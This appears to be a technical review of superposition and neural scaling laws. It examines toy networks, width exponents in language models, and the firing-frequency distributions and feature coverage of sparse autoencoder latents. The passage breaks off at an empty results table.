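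The critical width comes from comparing the loss from dropping a feature with the loss from representing it. Dropping a feature adds roughly the same loss at any width d, while representing it adds interference error that falls as 1/d. For equal frequencies, Guo and colleagues derive a critical width proportional to E log(N/E). With N = 10,000 features and E = 50, this expression equals about 265, but the formula doesn't specify the constant factor that multiplies it. The trained networks represented every feature at about 350 dimensions and above.

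Unequal frequencies raise the critical width and lower the loss at a given width. The critical width rises because the rarest features are the last to be represented as width increases. Guo and colleagues explain the lower loss by calculating how many dimensions each feature effectively occupies. More frequent features occupy more dimensions and so receive less interference. When the frequencies p_i differ only slightly from their mean, the reduction in loss is proportional to the sum of the squared differences.

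That approximation is crude even for mild inequality. At a = 0.2 and N = 10,000, the most frequent feature is about five times as frequent as the average. The calculation correctly predicted whether each feature's share of dimensions grows or shrinks, but overestimated the size of the change.

The studies also differed in which features had the longest directions. In the networks of Liu and colleagues, the most frequent features did. In the networks of Guo and colleagues that represented every feature, the most frequent features had the shortest directions, because they received less interference and so needed less correction from their length and bias. The length of a direction therefore doesn't reliably indicate how frequent a feature is.

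Guo and colleagues found a clear transition only for a up to about 1. At a = 2, the lengths varied continuously with rank, with no boundary between represented and dropped features. Their loss curves for unequal frequencies used E = 10, which restricts a to below 1 because no frequency can exceed 1. The evidence that the loss falls as 1/d for a between 1 and 1.5 therefore comes from networks with forced weight growth.

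In these experiments, skew does not affect the width exponent if the network represents nearly every feature and a is below about 1.5. It still affects the size of the loss, how the errors are divided between features, and how wide the network must be before the 1/d law begins.

### Evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues compared the toy results with four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the output head, the matrix with one row per token that turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token.

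Every row had a clearly nonzero length, which they took as evidence of strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d, although the data were too noisy to fit a line. Token frequencies in four text collections followed a power law with an exponent a near 1, whichever model family's tokenizer they used.

They then fitted the models' losses with a power law in width plus a constant for each combination of model family and text collection. All combinations shared the same width exponent, which was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models of Hoffmann and colleagues, they fitted the number of parameters as a function of width d and found that it grows as d^2.52. They took the exponent with which loss falls as parameters increase, 0.35, from a published replication. Multiplying the two exponents gives an implied width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

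Both exponents are close to 1, but each is about two standard errors below it. They are far from the weak-superposition prediction for tokens, which is that loss would hardly fall as width increased, because a is near 1.

The overlap measurement shows that the rows are not heavily clustered, but it does not show that training has arranged them to reduce interference. Random rows would also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, and no large set of rows could have a much smaller one.

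The toy network minimises squared error, whereas language models minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Liu and colleagues argue that this difference does not change the scaling, because when overlaps are small, the part of the cross-entropy that depends on width is also proportional to the squared overlap. They assume that the final activation vector points exactly along the correct token's row, so their derivation leaves out errors made in earlier layers.

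### Whether tokens can stand for features

A language model needs a row for every token because it must give every token a score. A zero row would give its token a score of zero in every context, which is not the same as a low probability. Training can make a rare token less likely by pointing its row away from the usual activations. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason language models develop strong superposition without forced weight growth. A token can therefore have a nonzero row even if the model has not learned when to predict it, so row length is a poor test of whether a feature has been dropped.

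A network may also have far more internal features than tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, d²/2 exceeds the number of tokens once the width passes 316, so even a small language model could represent every token strongly. Representing ten million internal features strongly would require a width above about 4,500. For a million equally frequent features with E = 50, the critical width would be about 500 before the constant factor, which is narrower than many language models, but unequal frequencies would raise it.

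Internal features could differ in frequency from tokens. A width exponent of 0.9 would also fit weak superposition with a = 1.9, and token frequencies rule this out only if tokens are the features that limit the loss.

Guo and colleagues point to a study by Sarkar and Deka that tests feature dropping more directly. Sarkar and Deka trained narrow student models to imitate a language model and found that when a student was too narrow, its loss would not fall below a floor. They attributed the floor to dropped features, and the width at which it appeared scaled as E log(N/E), as in the toy network.

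### Depth

Wider language models usually have more layers too, so a fit of loss to width alone also includes any improvement from depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that part of the loss comes from limited representation and part from limited processing, and that the two parts are probably similar in size in well-proportioned models.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add a separate term for depth. For a model with ℓ layers and training time τ, defined as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, their formula is

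L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_d/d + c_ℓ/ℓ + L_0

where L_0 is the irreducible loss. They argue that the exponents are the same for a broad class of models and data, and that feature frequencies mainly change the coefficients. If width and depth are in the best proportion, the width term is twice as large as the depth term, and together they fall as the number of parameters to the power −1/3. This is close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured.

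The depth term could explain why the measured width exponents are slightly below 1. Parameters grow roughly as d²ℓ, so the Chinchilla relationship implies that the number of layers ℓ grows roughly as d^0.52. If two thirds of the size-dependent loss falls as 1/d and one third as 1/ℓ, the combined exponent in width is about 0.84, within the uncertainty of the measured 0.88. Neither paper makes this calculation, and the two-to-one split is only approximate for the Chinchilla models.

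Liu and Gore fitted the formula to the Pythia and Chinchilla models with the exponents set in advance. The fits were good, but this shows only that the data are compatible with these exponents. For Pythia, Liu and Gore estimated the width and depth coefficients and the irreducible loss from six models, and they say the evidence for the width and depth terms is weaker than for the time term. They also fitted Farseer, another model family, but its width is exactly proportional to its depth, so that fit cannot separate the effects of width and depth.

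*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) examines 152 small language models of different widths and depths. It treats the 1/d result as conditional on "sufficiently balanced feature frequencies" and argues that a toy network with a single bottleneck is not enough to study how the balance between representation and processing changes with model size.

The two-layer transformers of Barkeshli and colleagues provide a rough outside check. If depth is constant and parameters grow as d², a loss that falls as 1/d should give a parameter exponent of 0.5. Of the exponents reported earlier, only those for text generated by small transformers were close to 0.5. The exponent for natural language was lower, and those for random walks and for text generated from the previous token alone were about twice as high. The structure of the data therefore affected the exponent, although limited width may not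 have been the main source of loss in every case.

Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore discuss the rival view that power laws in the data determine the exponents, and suggest that both views may hold at different stages of training. The exponents may depend on the data early on, when the model's predictions are spread over many tokens, but not later, when the predictions are more concentrated. Liu and Gore also co-wrote the original study and the papers by Guo and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, so these follow-ups are not independent replications.

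### Learning features in order or in parallel

Chen and colleagues studied how overlap affects the speed of training. They trained a network to reproduce 1,024 features, each multiplied by a coefficient. Feature i has coefficient i^(−b), and its frequency falls as i^(−a).

Without superposition, each feature has its own dimension. Training then moves the coefficient for feature i towards its target at a rate proportional to p_i. After time t, the network has learned the features up to a rank proportional to t^(1/a), and nearly all the remaining loss comes from the others:

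L(t) ∝ Σ_{i > t^(1/a)} i^(−(a+2b)) ∝ t^(−(a+2b−1)/a)

Frequency alone determines the order of learning, while importance affects how much each unlearned feature adds to the loss. The measured exponents matched the formula. At a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is only 0.09, the same as in the quantization model.

To create superposition, Chen and colleagues gave every feature a random direction in a space of 128, 256 or 512 dimensions. In the main experiments, they kept these directions fixed and trained only a matrix acting within this smaller space and a bias on each output, with a ReLU applied afterwards. In the middle of training, the loss fell with an exponent of about 1 for every combination of a and b tested. It then levelled off because of the limited width.

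With superposition, the errors on all features also fell at about the same rate. The network without superposition learned the features in order, starting from the most frequent. At t = 1,000, it had learned about 400 of the 1,024 features and had hardly begun on the rest.

Chen and colleagues describe the change as an acceleration of up to tenfold, which compares the exponents 0.09 and 1 rather than training times. The gain depends on importance. At b = 0.5, the formula without superposition gives an exponent of exactly 1 for every a, so overlap no longer improves the exponent. Chen and colleagues did not test larger values of b, for which the formula gives exponents above 1. Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of overlap, because the network without superposition has no bias or ReLU.

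Their explanation is that random directions mix frequent and rare features. Averaged over many random embeddings, every direction in the smaller space receives an equally strong training signal, so no part of the matrix should learn much faster than another. But in a single embedding, the most frequent feature accounts for 18% of all activations at a = 1.1 and 61% at a = 2, so the signal along its direction is much stronger than average. The averaged calculation also predicts exponential decay instead of 1/t decay. Chen and colleagues found the 1/t law only with the ReLU and bias, and say its origin is unexplained.

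Because the embedding is random and fixed, training cannot change which features share dimensions or give a frequent feature more room. Chen and colleagues also tested a trainable embedding at a = 1.1 and b = 0. The exponents were 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99 for the three widths, and the loss was slightly lower than with a fixed embedding. The faster decay therefore does not require fixed directions in this case. The test does not cover steeper frequency distributions, where arranging the features by frequency should matter more.

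At a = 1.1 and b = 0, the final loss of the fixed-embedding networks fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01. Chen and colleagues consider this consistent with the law of Liu and colleagues, in which loss is roughly inversely proportional to width, but the measured decline is clearly steeper.

The time exponent of 1 does not match language models. When Liu and Gore let the exponent vary in fits to four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. They attribute the exponent of one third to softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. Chen and colleagues' network has no softmax and minimises squared error, so it may show how overlap changes the order of learning without predicting how fast a language model's loss falls.

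## How often dictionary latents fire

Counting how often the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fire gives more direct evidence about feature frequencies than loss curves do. Several values of the frequency exponent a can fit the same loss curve. The counts show very unequal frequencies, but the fitted exponents for language models range from 0.57 to 1.2. The counts also measure latent frequencies, which can differ from the frequencies of the underlying features.

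### Making a rank-frequency curve

A researcher runs the model over a sample of text and computes each latent's frequency, which is the fraction of tokens on which it is nonzero. The researcher then ranks the latents from most to least frequent and plots frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. If frequency is proportional to rank^(−a), the curve is a straight line with slope −a. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the frequency falls by a factor of 100^a, which is 100 at a = 1 and 1,000 at a = 1.5.

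The frequencies add up to the average number of latents active per token, which corresponds to the activation density E. The experimenter largely controls this number, for example by choosing k in a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k strongest latents active on each token. With 32,768 latents and a = 1, a pure power law allows an average of at most 11 active latents per token. Many SAEs have more, which flattens the top of the curve.

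In a small sample, chance makes equally frequent latents look unequal. Suppose 1,000 latents each fire on one token in 100,000 on average, and the sample has 100,000 tokens. About 368 latents will never fire, 368 will fire once, 184 twice and 80 three times or more. Sorting the latents by count then produces a falling curve, even though the differences are noise. Real text makes the problem worse, because a latent for Basque may fire hundreds of times in one document and never in the next thousand. The number of documents in the sample can therefore matter more than the number of tokens.

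Latents that never fire in the sample are called dead. A logarithmic axis cannot show a frequency of zero, so dead latents do not appear on the plot. Their absence shortens the tail but does not change the slope at higher ranks.

The fitted slope also depends on which ranks are included, because measured curves are usually flatter for frequent latents and steeper for rare ones. If a regression uses every rank from 100 to 10,000, 91% of the points lie beyond rank 1,000, so the less frequent latents largely determine the slope.

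### Power law or log-normal

Latent frequencies could instead be log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. On logarithmic axes, a log-normal rank-frequency curve bends steadily downwards, but it can look almost straight over a limited range.

Log-normal frequencies can easily be mistaken for a power law. If 16,384 latents have exactly log-normal frequencies, a straight line fitted to log frequency against log rank between ranks 100 and 10,000 has an R² (the share of variance it explains) of 0.96, however wide the distribution is. Fitted to all ranks, the line still has an R² of 0.82. A high R² is therefore weak evidence for a power law, especially because sorting guarantees a smoothly falling curve.

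Comparing slopes within the range distinguishes a power law from a log-normal curve better than the overall slope does. A power law has the same slope everywhere, while a log-normal curve with an overall slope of −0.74 between ranks 100 and 10,000 has a slope of −0.51 up to rank 1,000 and −0.97 after it. A histogram of the log frequencies also helps. For a power law with a = 1, each tenfold range of frequency contains ten times as many latents as the range above it, until the dictionary runs out. A formal comparison would fit both distributions to the raw counts, allow for counting noise and check the fits on new text.

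### Slopes in Gemma Scope

In their 2025 paper on SAE scaling, Michaud and colleagues measured how often latents fire in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the log-log slope of firing frequency against rank was −0.74 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000, so the frequencies fell by factors of about 30 and 14.

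These slopes mean a = 0.74 and a = 0.57. Michaud and colleagues define α as a − 1, so α should be −0.26 and −0.43. They instead report values of about 0.5 to 0.7, apparently because they did not subtract the 1. Values of α that high would require slopes of −1.5 to −1.7, with frequencies falling by a factor of 1,000 or more.

The mistake matters because their simplest scaling argument requires a > 1. The argument adapts the quantization model by replacing one slot per quantum with one latent per feature, so the loss that more latents could remove falls as N^(−(a−1)), where N is the number of latents.

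With a finite number of features and a below 1, this loss still falls, but not as a power law. With ten million features and a = 0.74, an SAE with 16,384 latents misses 82% of all feature activity, and one with twice as many misses 78%. Doubling from one million to two million latents lowers the missing share from 46% to 35%. On logarithmic axes, the loss curve would therefore bend downwards rather than form a straight line.

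The slopes do not support the argument, but they do not refute it either, because features could have an exponent above 1 even if latents do not. Michaud and colleagues also suggest that neural scaling exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 might equal a − 1, which would put a above 1. Their misreading makes the latent slopes look roughly compatible with those values, but the slopes put a below 1.

The two slopes may differ because of curvature. Rank 10,000 is 61% of the way through the smaller dictionary but only 31% of the way through the larger one. If both SAEs had log-normal frequencies with the same spread, a slope of −0.74 in the smaller one would imply −0.59 in the larger one, close to the measured −0.57. A single power law would give the same slope in both. Two SAEs are too few to confirm this explanation, since they may differ in more than size.

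### Other language-model measurements

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a Zipf curve with an offset, 1/(i + β)^a, to how often latents fire in open-source SAEs from OpenAI, where i is a latent's frequency rank. For activations the size of GPT-2's, the exponent a was about 1.0 and the offset β about 6.8. The offset flattens the curve for the most frequent latents, so the slope on log-log axes is only −0.13 at rank 1, compared with −0.94 at rank 100.

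The fit had an R² of 0.982 overall and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. If these values refer to the logarithms of the frequencies, the second is higher than a log-normal curve would normally give. Beyond rank 20,000, latents fired less often than the fit predicted. Ayonrinde suggests that these latents are under-trained. A latent that fires rarely gets few updates, so it becomes less useful and fires even less.

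In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on the second layer of Gemma 2 2B. Power-law fits to the middle of the curve gave exponents between 1.00 and 1.20, with R² between 0.868 and 0.887, and the tail was steeper. A fit of this quality isn't enough to identify a power law, as the log-normal calculation shows.

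The sample had only 100,000 tokens, or about 200 passages of 512 tokens, which is too few to measure latents for specialised topics. Still, each latent fired about 390 times on average, so counting noise probably does not explain the whole drop in the tail.

These SAEs and those in Gemma Scope are all trained on activations from Gemma 2 models, but their exponents differ by at least 0.26. Training length may explain part of the gap. Peter and Søgaard trained on 50 million tokens, at most a tenth as many as Gemma Scope used, and under-trained rare latents would make the curve steeper. The type of SAE, the layer and the fitted range may also contribute. A measured exponent therefore depends on the SAE and the method as well as the language model.

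| Work | SAE | What the fit covers | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | ranks 100 to 10,000 | 0.74 |
| Michaud and colleagues | Gemma Scope, 32,000 latents | ranks 100 to 10,000 | 0.57 |
| Ayonrinde | open-source SAEs from OpenAI | whole curve, with an offset | about 1.0 |
| Peter and Søgaard | Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 to 65,000 latents | middle of the curve | 1.00 to 1.20 |

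### Retrieval and vision models

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on document-search models in *Latent Terms*. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, with 16 active per token. For one of these models, they plotted how often each latent fired over a large text collection. A group of latents fired extremely often, and the rest of the curve was flatter than the curve for word frequencies. They call the distribution Zipfian but "not a perfect fit". Since word frequencies have an exponent near 1, the flatter curve suggests an exponent below 1 for most of these latents.

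In *Visual Words Meet BM25*, Han, Park and Seo (2026) used an SAE with 18,432 latents on the vision model SigLIP2. They describe the latent frequencies as highly unequal and roughly Zipfian. These frequencies count the images in which a latent appears, so they are not directly comparable with those for text.

SigLIP2 divides each image into 729 patches, and 16 latents are active on each patch. If patches were independent, a latent that fires on one patch in a thousand would appear in about half of all images. Counting by image therefore reduces the differences between common latents. Of the about 3,100 latents active in each image, Han and colleagues also keep only the 16 with the largest total activation. This removes many appearances of latents that cover only a few patches.

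### Imposing a Zipf distribution

Ayonrinde also trained SAEs with the latents' firing frequencies fixed in advance. A TopK SAE activates k latents for each token. Ayonrinde's "Feature Choice" SAE instead activates each latent on a set number of tokens in every batch, using the tokens that best match that latent. One version gave every latent the same number of tokens, and another set the numbers by a Zipf distribution.

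The Zipf version scored more than 10% higher on loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations.

Making every latent fire on the same number of tokens works badly for both rare and common features. In these experiments, an average latent fired on 0.8% of tokens, or about 12 in a batch of 1,536. Under the uniform rule, a latent for Basque would have to fire on 12 tokens in every batch, even when the batch contained no Basque. A latent for a feature present on a third of tokens would fire on only 12 of the roughly 500 tokens where the feature occurs.

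The result is good evidence against equal frequencies, but not for a power law in particular, because Ayonrinde does not report a comparison with other unequal distributions, such as a log-normal or a power law with a = 0.7. The Zipf parameters also came from SAEs trained without the constraint, so they may reflect how SAEs divide up activations rather than how often features occur. The test provides little evidence about the tail of the distribution, because a latent that must fire in every batch of 1,536 tokens can't have a frequency below about one in 1,500.

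### The most frequent latents

Latents at the top of the curve, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, are called dense latents. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents are artefacts of SAE training. They took the activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of less frequent latents, dense latents appeared again. Dense latents therefore depend on particular directions in the model's activations.

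Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to reconstruct a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is always present and each latent fires half the time, the curve shows two latents at 50% instead of one feature at 100%. In the toy network's antipodal pairs, by contrast, two separate features share one dimension.

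Sun and colleagues found that some dense latents track the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or context. Others separate content words from function words, affect how uncertain the model's prediction is, or promote next tokens that start with a given letter. Some seem to stand for whatever the current passage is about, so their meaning changes from text to text and their frequency is not that of any one topic. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

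Dense latents are natural candidates for dedicated dimensions. In the earlier calculation with random directions, a feature should get its own dimension if its frequency exceeds the average activity per shared dimension. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so with 100 features active at once, the threshold would be about 4%. A feature as frequent as any dense latent would exceed this threshold. Sun and colleagues' experiments do not show whether the model keeps those directions free of other features.

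### The rarest latents

A 2023 replication of Anthropic's early SAE work, on a one-layer language model, found that the latents formed two separate groups by how often they fired. About 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and the others fired much more often.

Almost all the rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction, which determines when a latent fires. For 97.5% of them, the encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average. Their decoder directions, which determine what each latent adds to the reconstruction, varied. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired together. Removing the whole group lowered the SAE's reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

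This group was therefore not a collection of thousands of different rare features. A power law fitted through both groups would have misrepresented the tail. Another SAE, trained with a different random seed, had nearly the same encoder direction. This suggests the direction reflects something in the language model, but nobody has established what it means.

Some SAEs have a smaller share of rare latents. They made up only about 7% of the latents in Anthropic's original SAE, and an SAE trained on a two-layer model had few. In the replication, the rare latents also fired more often late in training, so their place on the curve depended partly on when training stopped.

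### How SAE training bends the curve

In feature splitting, an SAE uses several latents for one feature, each covering some of its occurrences. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, one latent that promotes tokens starting with "c" fires on 14% of tokens, and another that promotes tokens starting with "cu" fires on 0.6%. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest that splitting may be one reason SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents.

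Splitting can make the curve steeper or flatter. Suppose the feature at rank i gets a number of latents proportional to i^(−u), with u below 1, and each occurrence of the feature activates exactly one of them. The latents then follow a power law with exponent (a − u)/(1 − u). With u = 0.5, a feature exponent of 1.2 becomes 1.4, one of 0.9 becomes 0.8, and one of exactly 1 stays at 1. This form of splitting could not turn a feature exponent above 1 into the Gemma Scope slopes, but stronger splitting could. For example, if each feature gets latents in proportion to its frequency, all latents fire equally often and the slope is zero.

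In feature absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some tokens where both should fire. Suppose an SAE has a latent for animals and another for dogs. Both should fire on the word "dog", but the sparsity penalty is lower if the dog latent adds both directions and the animal latent stays inactive. If animals occur on 1% of tokens and dogs on 0.3%, the animal latent fires on only 0.7%. Absorption makes general latents fire less often, so it tends to flatten the upper part of the curve.

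An SAE can similarly reduce the number of active latents by learning one latent for a combination of features. If two independent features each occur on 10% of tokens, a latent for both together fires on 1%, and the two separate latents then fire on 9% each. The curve now includes a fairly rare latent that doesn't correspond to an extra feature in the network.

The penalty also makes a latent less likely to fire when its feature is weak, because firing would increase the penalty by more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. Measured frequencies are then too low, especially for features that are often weak. In a TopK SAE, measured frequencies can instead be too high, because every token gets k latents, including tokens that need fewer. The token that marks the beginning of a text always has the same activations, so one latent should be enough for it, but even Ayonrinde's SAE, which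 can use fewer latents on easy tokens, used about 10.

### Why features might be Zipf-like

Ayonrinde suggests that features, like words, follow Zipf's law because they are units of meaning. Latents that each fire on one word would follow the law directly, since each fires as often as its word appears. But in the retrieval SAEs, Clavié and colleagues classified only about a third of latents as tied to particular words. Most represented broad topics, whose frequencies depend heavily on which documents are in the sample.

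Ayonrinde also suggests that latent frequencies are unequal because some concepts are more common in the world than others. This fits vision models too, which do not read words but still have very unequal latent frequencies. However, it does not explain why the frequencies should follow a power law. If a feature occurs only when several independent conditions hold, its frequency is the product of their probabilities. Products of many factors tend to be log-normal, so this mechanism would produce the distribution that is easiest to mistake for a power law.

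Ayonrinde also proposes preferential attachment, in which latents that fire often early in training get more updates, become more useful and then fire even more often. This effect would come from SAE training, so it could produce a Zipf-like curve even if the network's features had some other distribution.

The comparison with an untrained SAE gives this explanation only partial support. The curve followed the Zipf fit up to about rank 3,000 before training and about rank 24,000 after. Since random latents can produce part of the curve, that part is not evidence of learned features. But training mainly made latents beyond rank 3,000 fire more often, whereas preferential attachment alone should have left them further behind. An extra loss term that revives dead latents could account for some of the change.

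Synthetic data could help separate the effects of training from the frequencies of features, because the experimenter sets those frequencies. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for SAEs, uses Zipfian feature frequencies by default, citing Ayonrinde's work among its reasons, but also allows every feature to have the same frequency. If SAEs trained on equally frequent features still had latents with Zipf-like firing frequencies, the curves measured in language models would be weak evidence that the models' features are Zipf-like.

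## Which features a dictionary of a given size finds

Firing counts only cover features that the SAE has a latent for. To learn which features an SAE misses, researchers need a list of features from another source. Some have used named concepts, such as cities and chemical elements, and others have made synthetic data with features they chose. In both cases, SAEs mostly find common features and miss rare ones.

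### Concept frequency and dictionary size

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. They checked whether each SAE had latents for particular elements, cities, animals and foods, testing 100 to 200 concepts in each category.

For each concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept's name and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether the explanation was specifically about the concept or part of it. The researchers estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text resembling the SAE's training data. They chose concepts whose names are single words with few other meanings, although "lead" still produced false matches.

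The chance of finding a latent for a concept increased with the concept's frequency, following an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. Larger SAEs found rarer concepts. In every SAE, the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive latents (those that fired at least once in ten million tokens). The thresholds were similar in all four categories.

| Latents | Dead | Alive | Frequency at which the chance passes 50% |
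|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | just under 1 in 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | just under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | just under 1 in 12 million |

When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of alive latents, the three curves nearly coincided. They infer that finding a latent for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion alive latents.

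The number of alive latents in the largest SAE is uncertain. A latent that fires independently on each token with a probability of one in 12 million has a 43% chance of never firing in a sample of ten million tokens. Some of the 22 million latents counted as dead may therefore be working latents for rare features.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The SAE may still represent the others through combinations of latents. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The model may also represent some boroughs in layers that the SAE did not cover.

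The SAE's training data closely resembled the model's own, so the experiment can't show whether the threshold depends on the SAE's data or the model's. The SAE may have seen rare concepts too seldom to learn them, or the model may never have formed separate features for them. Training an SAE on specialised text could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of general text but once in 100,000 tokens of a specialised collection. If the threshold depends on the concept's frequency in the SAE's data, an SAE trained on that collection should find it with about 100,000 alive latents. If the model has no separate feature for the concept, specialised text won't help.

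### Features that may stay out of reach

Chris Olah argues in a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that most features may be too rare for SAEs to find. An SAE with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude's knowledge also covered small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found. Olah adds that models may also have features for memorised passages, which would be numerous and extremely rare. He calls these unseen features the "dark matter" of neural networks.

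The results of Templeton and colleagues suggest that finding features a hundred times rarer would take about a hundred times as many alive latents. If an SAE must see each feature a fixed number of times to learn it, it would also need a hundred times as much training data. Training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, so it would rise by a factor of 10,000.

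Minimising the loss for a given amount of compute would not produce such an SAE. In the fits of Templeton and colleagues, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of training steps. As an SAE scaled this way grew, its training data would contain fewer examples of the rarest features it was meant to find, which may be one reason so many latents in the largest SAE were dead.

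Olah's estimate assumes that each coffee shop or intersection has its own feature. A model could instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for its type, its neighbourhood and the words in its name. The number of missing features could then be much smaller than the number of facts the model knows. Olah leaves open whether a far more efficient form of dictionary learning could find the rare features.

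### Dividing latents between features

A larger SAE uses only some of its extra latents for new features. Of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, the smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The two larger SAEs also had latents for earthquakes, which had no counterpart in the smallest.

Michaud and colleagues model this choice in their paper on SAE scaling, adapting Ari Brill's *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* (2024). They assume that each latent belongs to one feature and that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. If feature i gets n_i latents and then has an average loss of L_i(n_i) when active, the SAE's expected loss is

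Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ_i n_i = N

where N is the total number of latents. The best SAE divides its latents so as to minimise this sum.

In the simplest case, every feature is discrete: it is either absent or present at a fixed strength. When present, it contributes a loss of 1 without a latent and λ with one, where λ is the sparsity penalty. A first latent for feature i therefore reduces the expected loss by p_i(1 − λ), and a second doesn't reduce it further. The SAE learns one latent for each of the N most frequent features and misses the rest, as in the quantization model.

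A feature can also take a continuous range of values, such as the points on a circle. Michaud and colleagues call this a feature manifold. More latents can then keep reducing its loss, because each one covers a smaller part of the manifold. If L(n) = n^(−β) for every feature, the best allocation gives each feature latents until one more would save equally much on any of them. This gives

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−a/(1+β))

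The SAE stops finding new features at about the rank where n_i falls to 1. If β is larger than a − 1, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than a − 1, latents concentrate on the most frequent features, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/a).

At a = 1.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a hundred times as many latents find only 25 times as many features. In a large SAE, the most frequent feature gets about a third of the latents, and the top ten get about 70%. The loss still falls as N^(−β), so a smooth scaling curve doesn't show that the SAE keeps finding features at the same rate.

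A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents and a = 1.5, in which the most frequent feature was a manifold and the rest were discrete. When β was far below a − 1, the SAE found only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold. If the sparsity penalty is ignored, the equal-savings rule gives about 2.9 million features for β = 0.05.

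### Whether real features absorb latents

Michaud and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05. The points on a hollow sphere all have the same length, but the strength of a real feature's activation can vary. When they let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each axis.

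If real features behave like this, each takes only a limited number of latents, and a larger SAE goes on to learn rarer features. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against a pile-up, though they don't claim to have settled the question.

Latents packed tightly on a manifold should have nearly parallel directions. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope SAEs. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, those neighbours were dead. An SAE trained on the image model Inception-v1 had many more near-parallel latents, but these could be duplicates rather than latents packed on a manifold. The test is less sensitive for manifolds with many dimensions, because latents can cover them without being so close together.

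Firing frequencies provide another check, which Michaud and colleagues do not make. If every feature were a manifold and each occurrence activated one of its latents, then at a = 1.5 and β = 0.05, all the latents in a 16,000-latent SAE would fire at rates within a factor of two of each other. The Gemma Scope frequencies reported earlier are far more unequal. A severe pile-up across all features is therefore unlikely, although a few manifolds could still absorb many latents.

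The Claude results could have several explanations. In the allocation model, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as N^(−a) if the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If latents pile up, it falls as N^(−(1+β)), regardless of a. Between the smallest and largest Claude SAEs, the number of alive latents rose about 11-fold and the threshold frequency fell by about the same factor. If the features are discrete, this suggests a is close to 1, because a = 1.5 would give a 39-fold fall. But a pile-up with β = 0.05 would give a 13-fold fall, which is hard to distinguish from the measured one. Limited training could also produce the pattern if the number of training tokens grew roughly in proportion to the number of alive latents.

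### Tests with known features

In synthetic data, we know which features exist. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE the same number of latents and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

In one version, every feature was active on 0.625% of samples. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 6% to three in a million, with the same number of features in each tenfold range. The versions differed in how unequal the frequencies were, but both had about 20 active features per sample.

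| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
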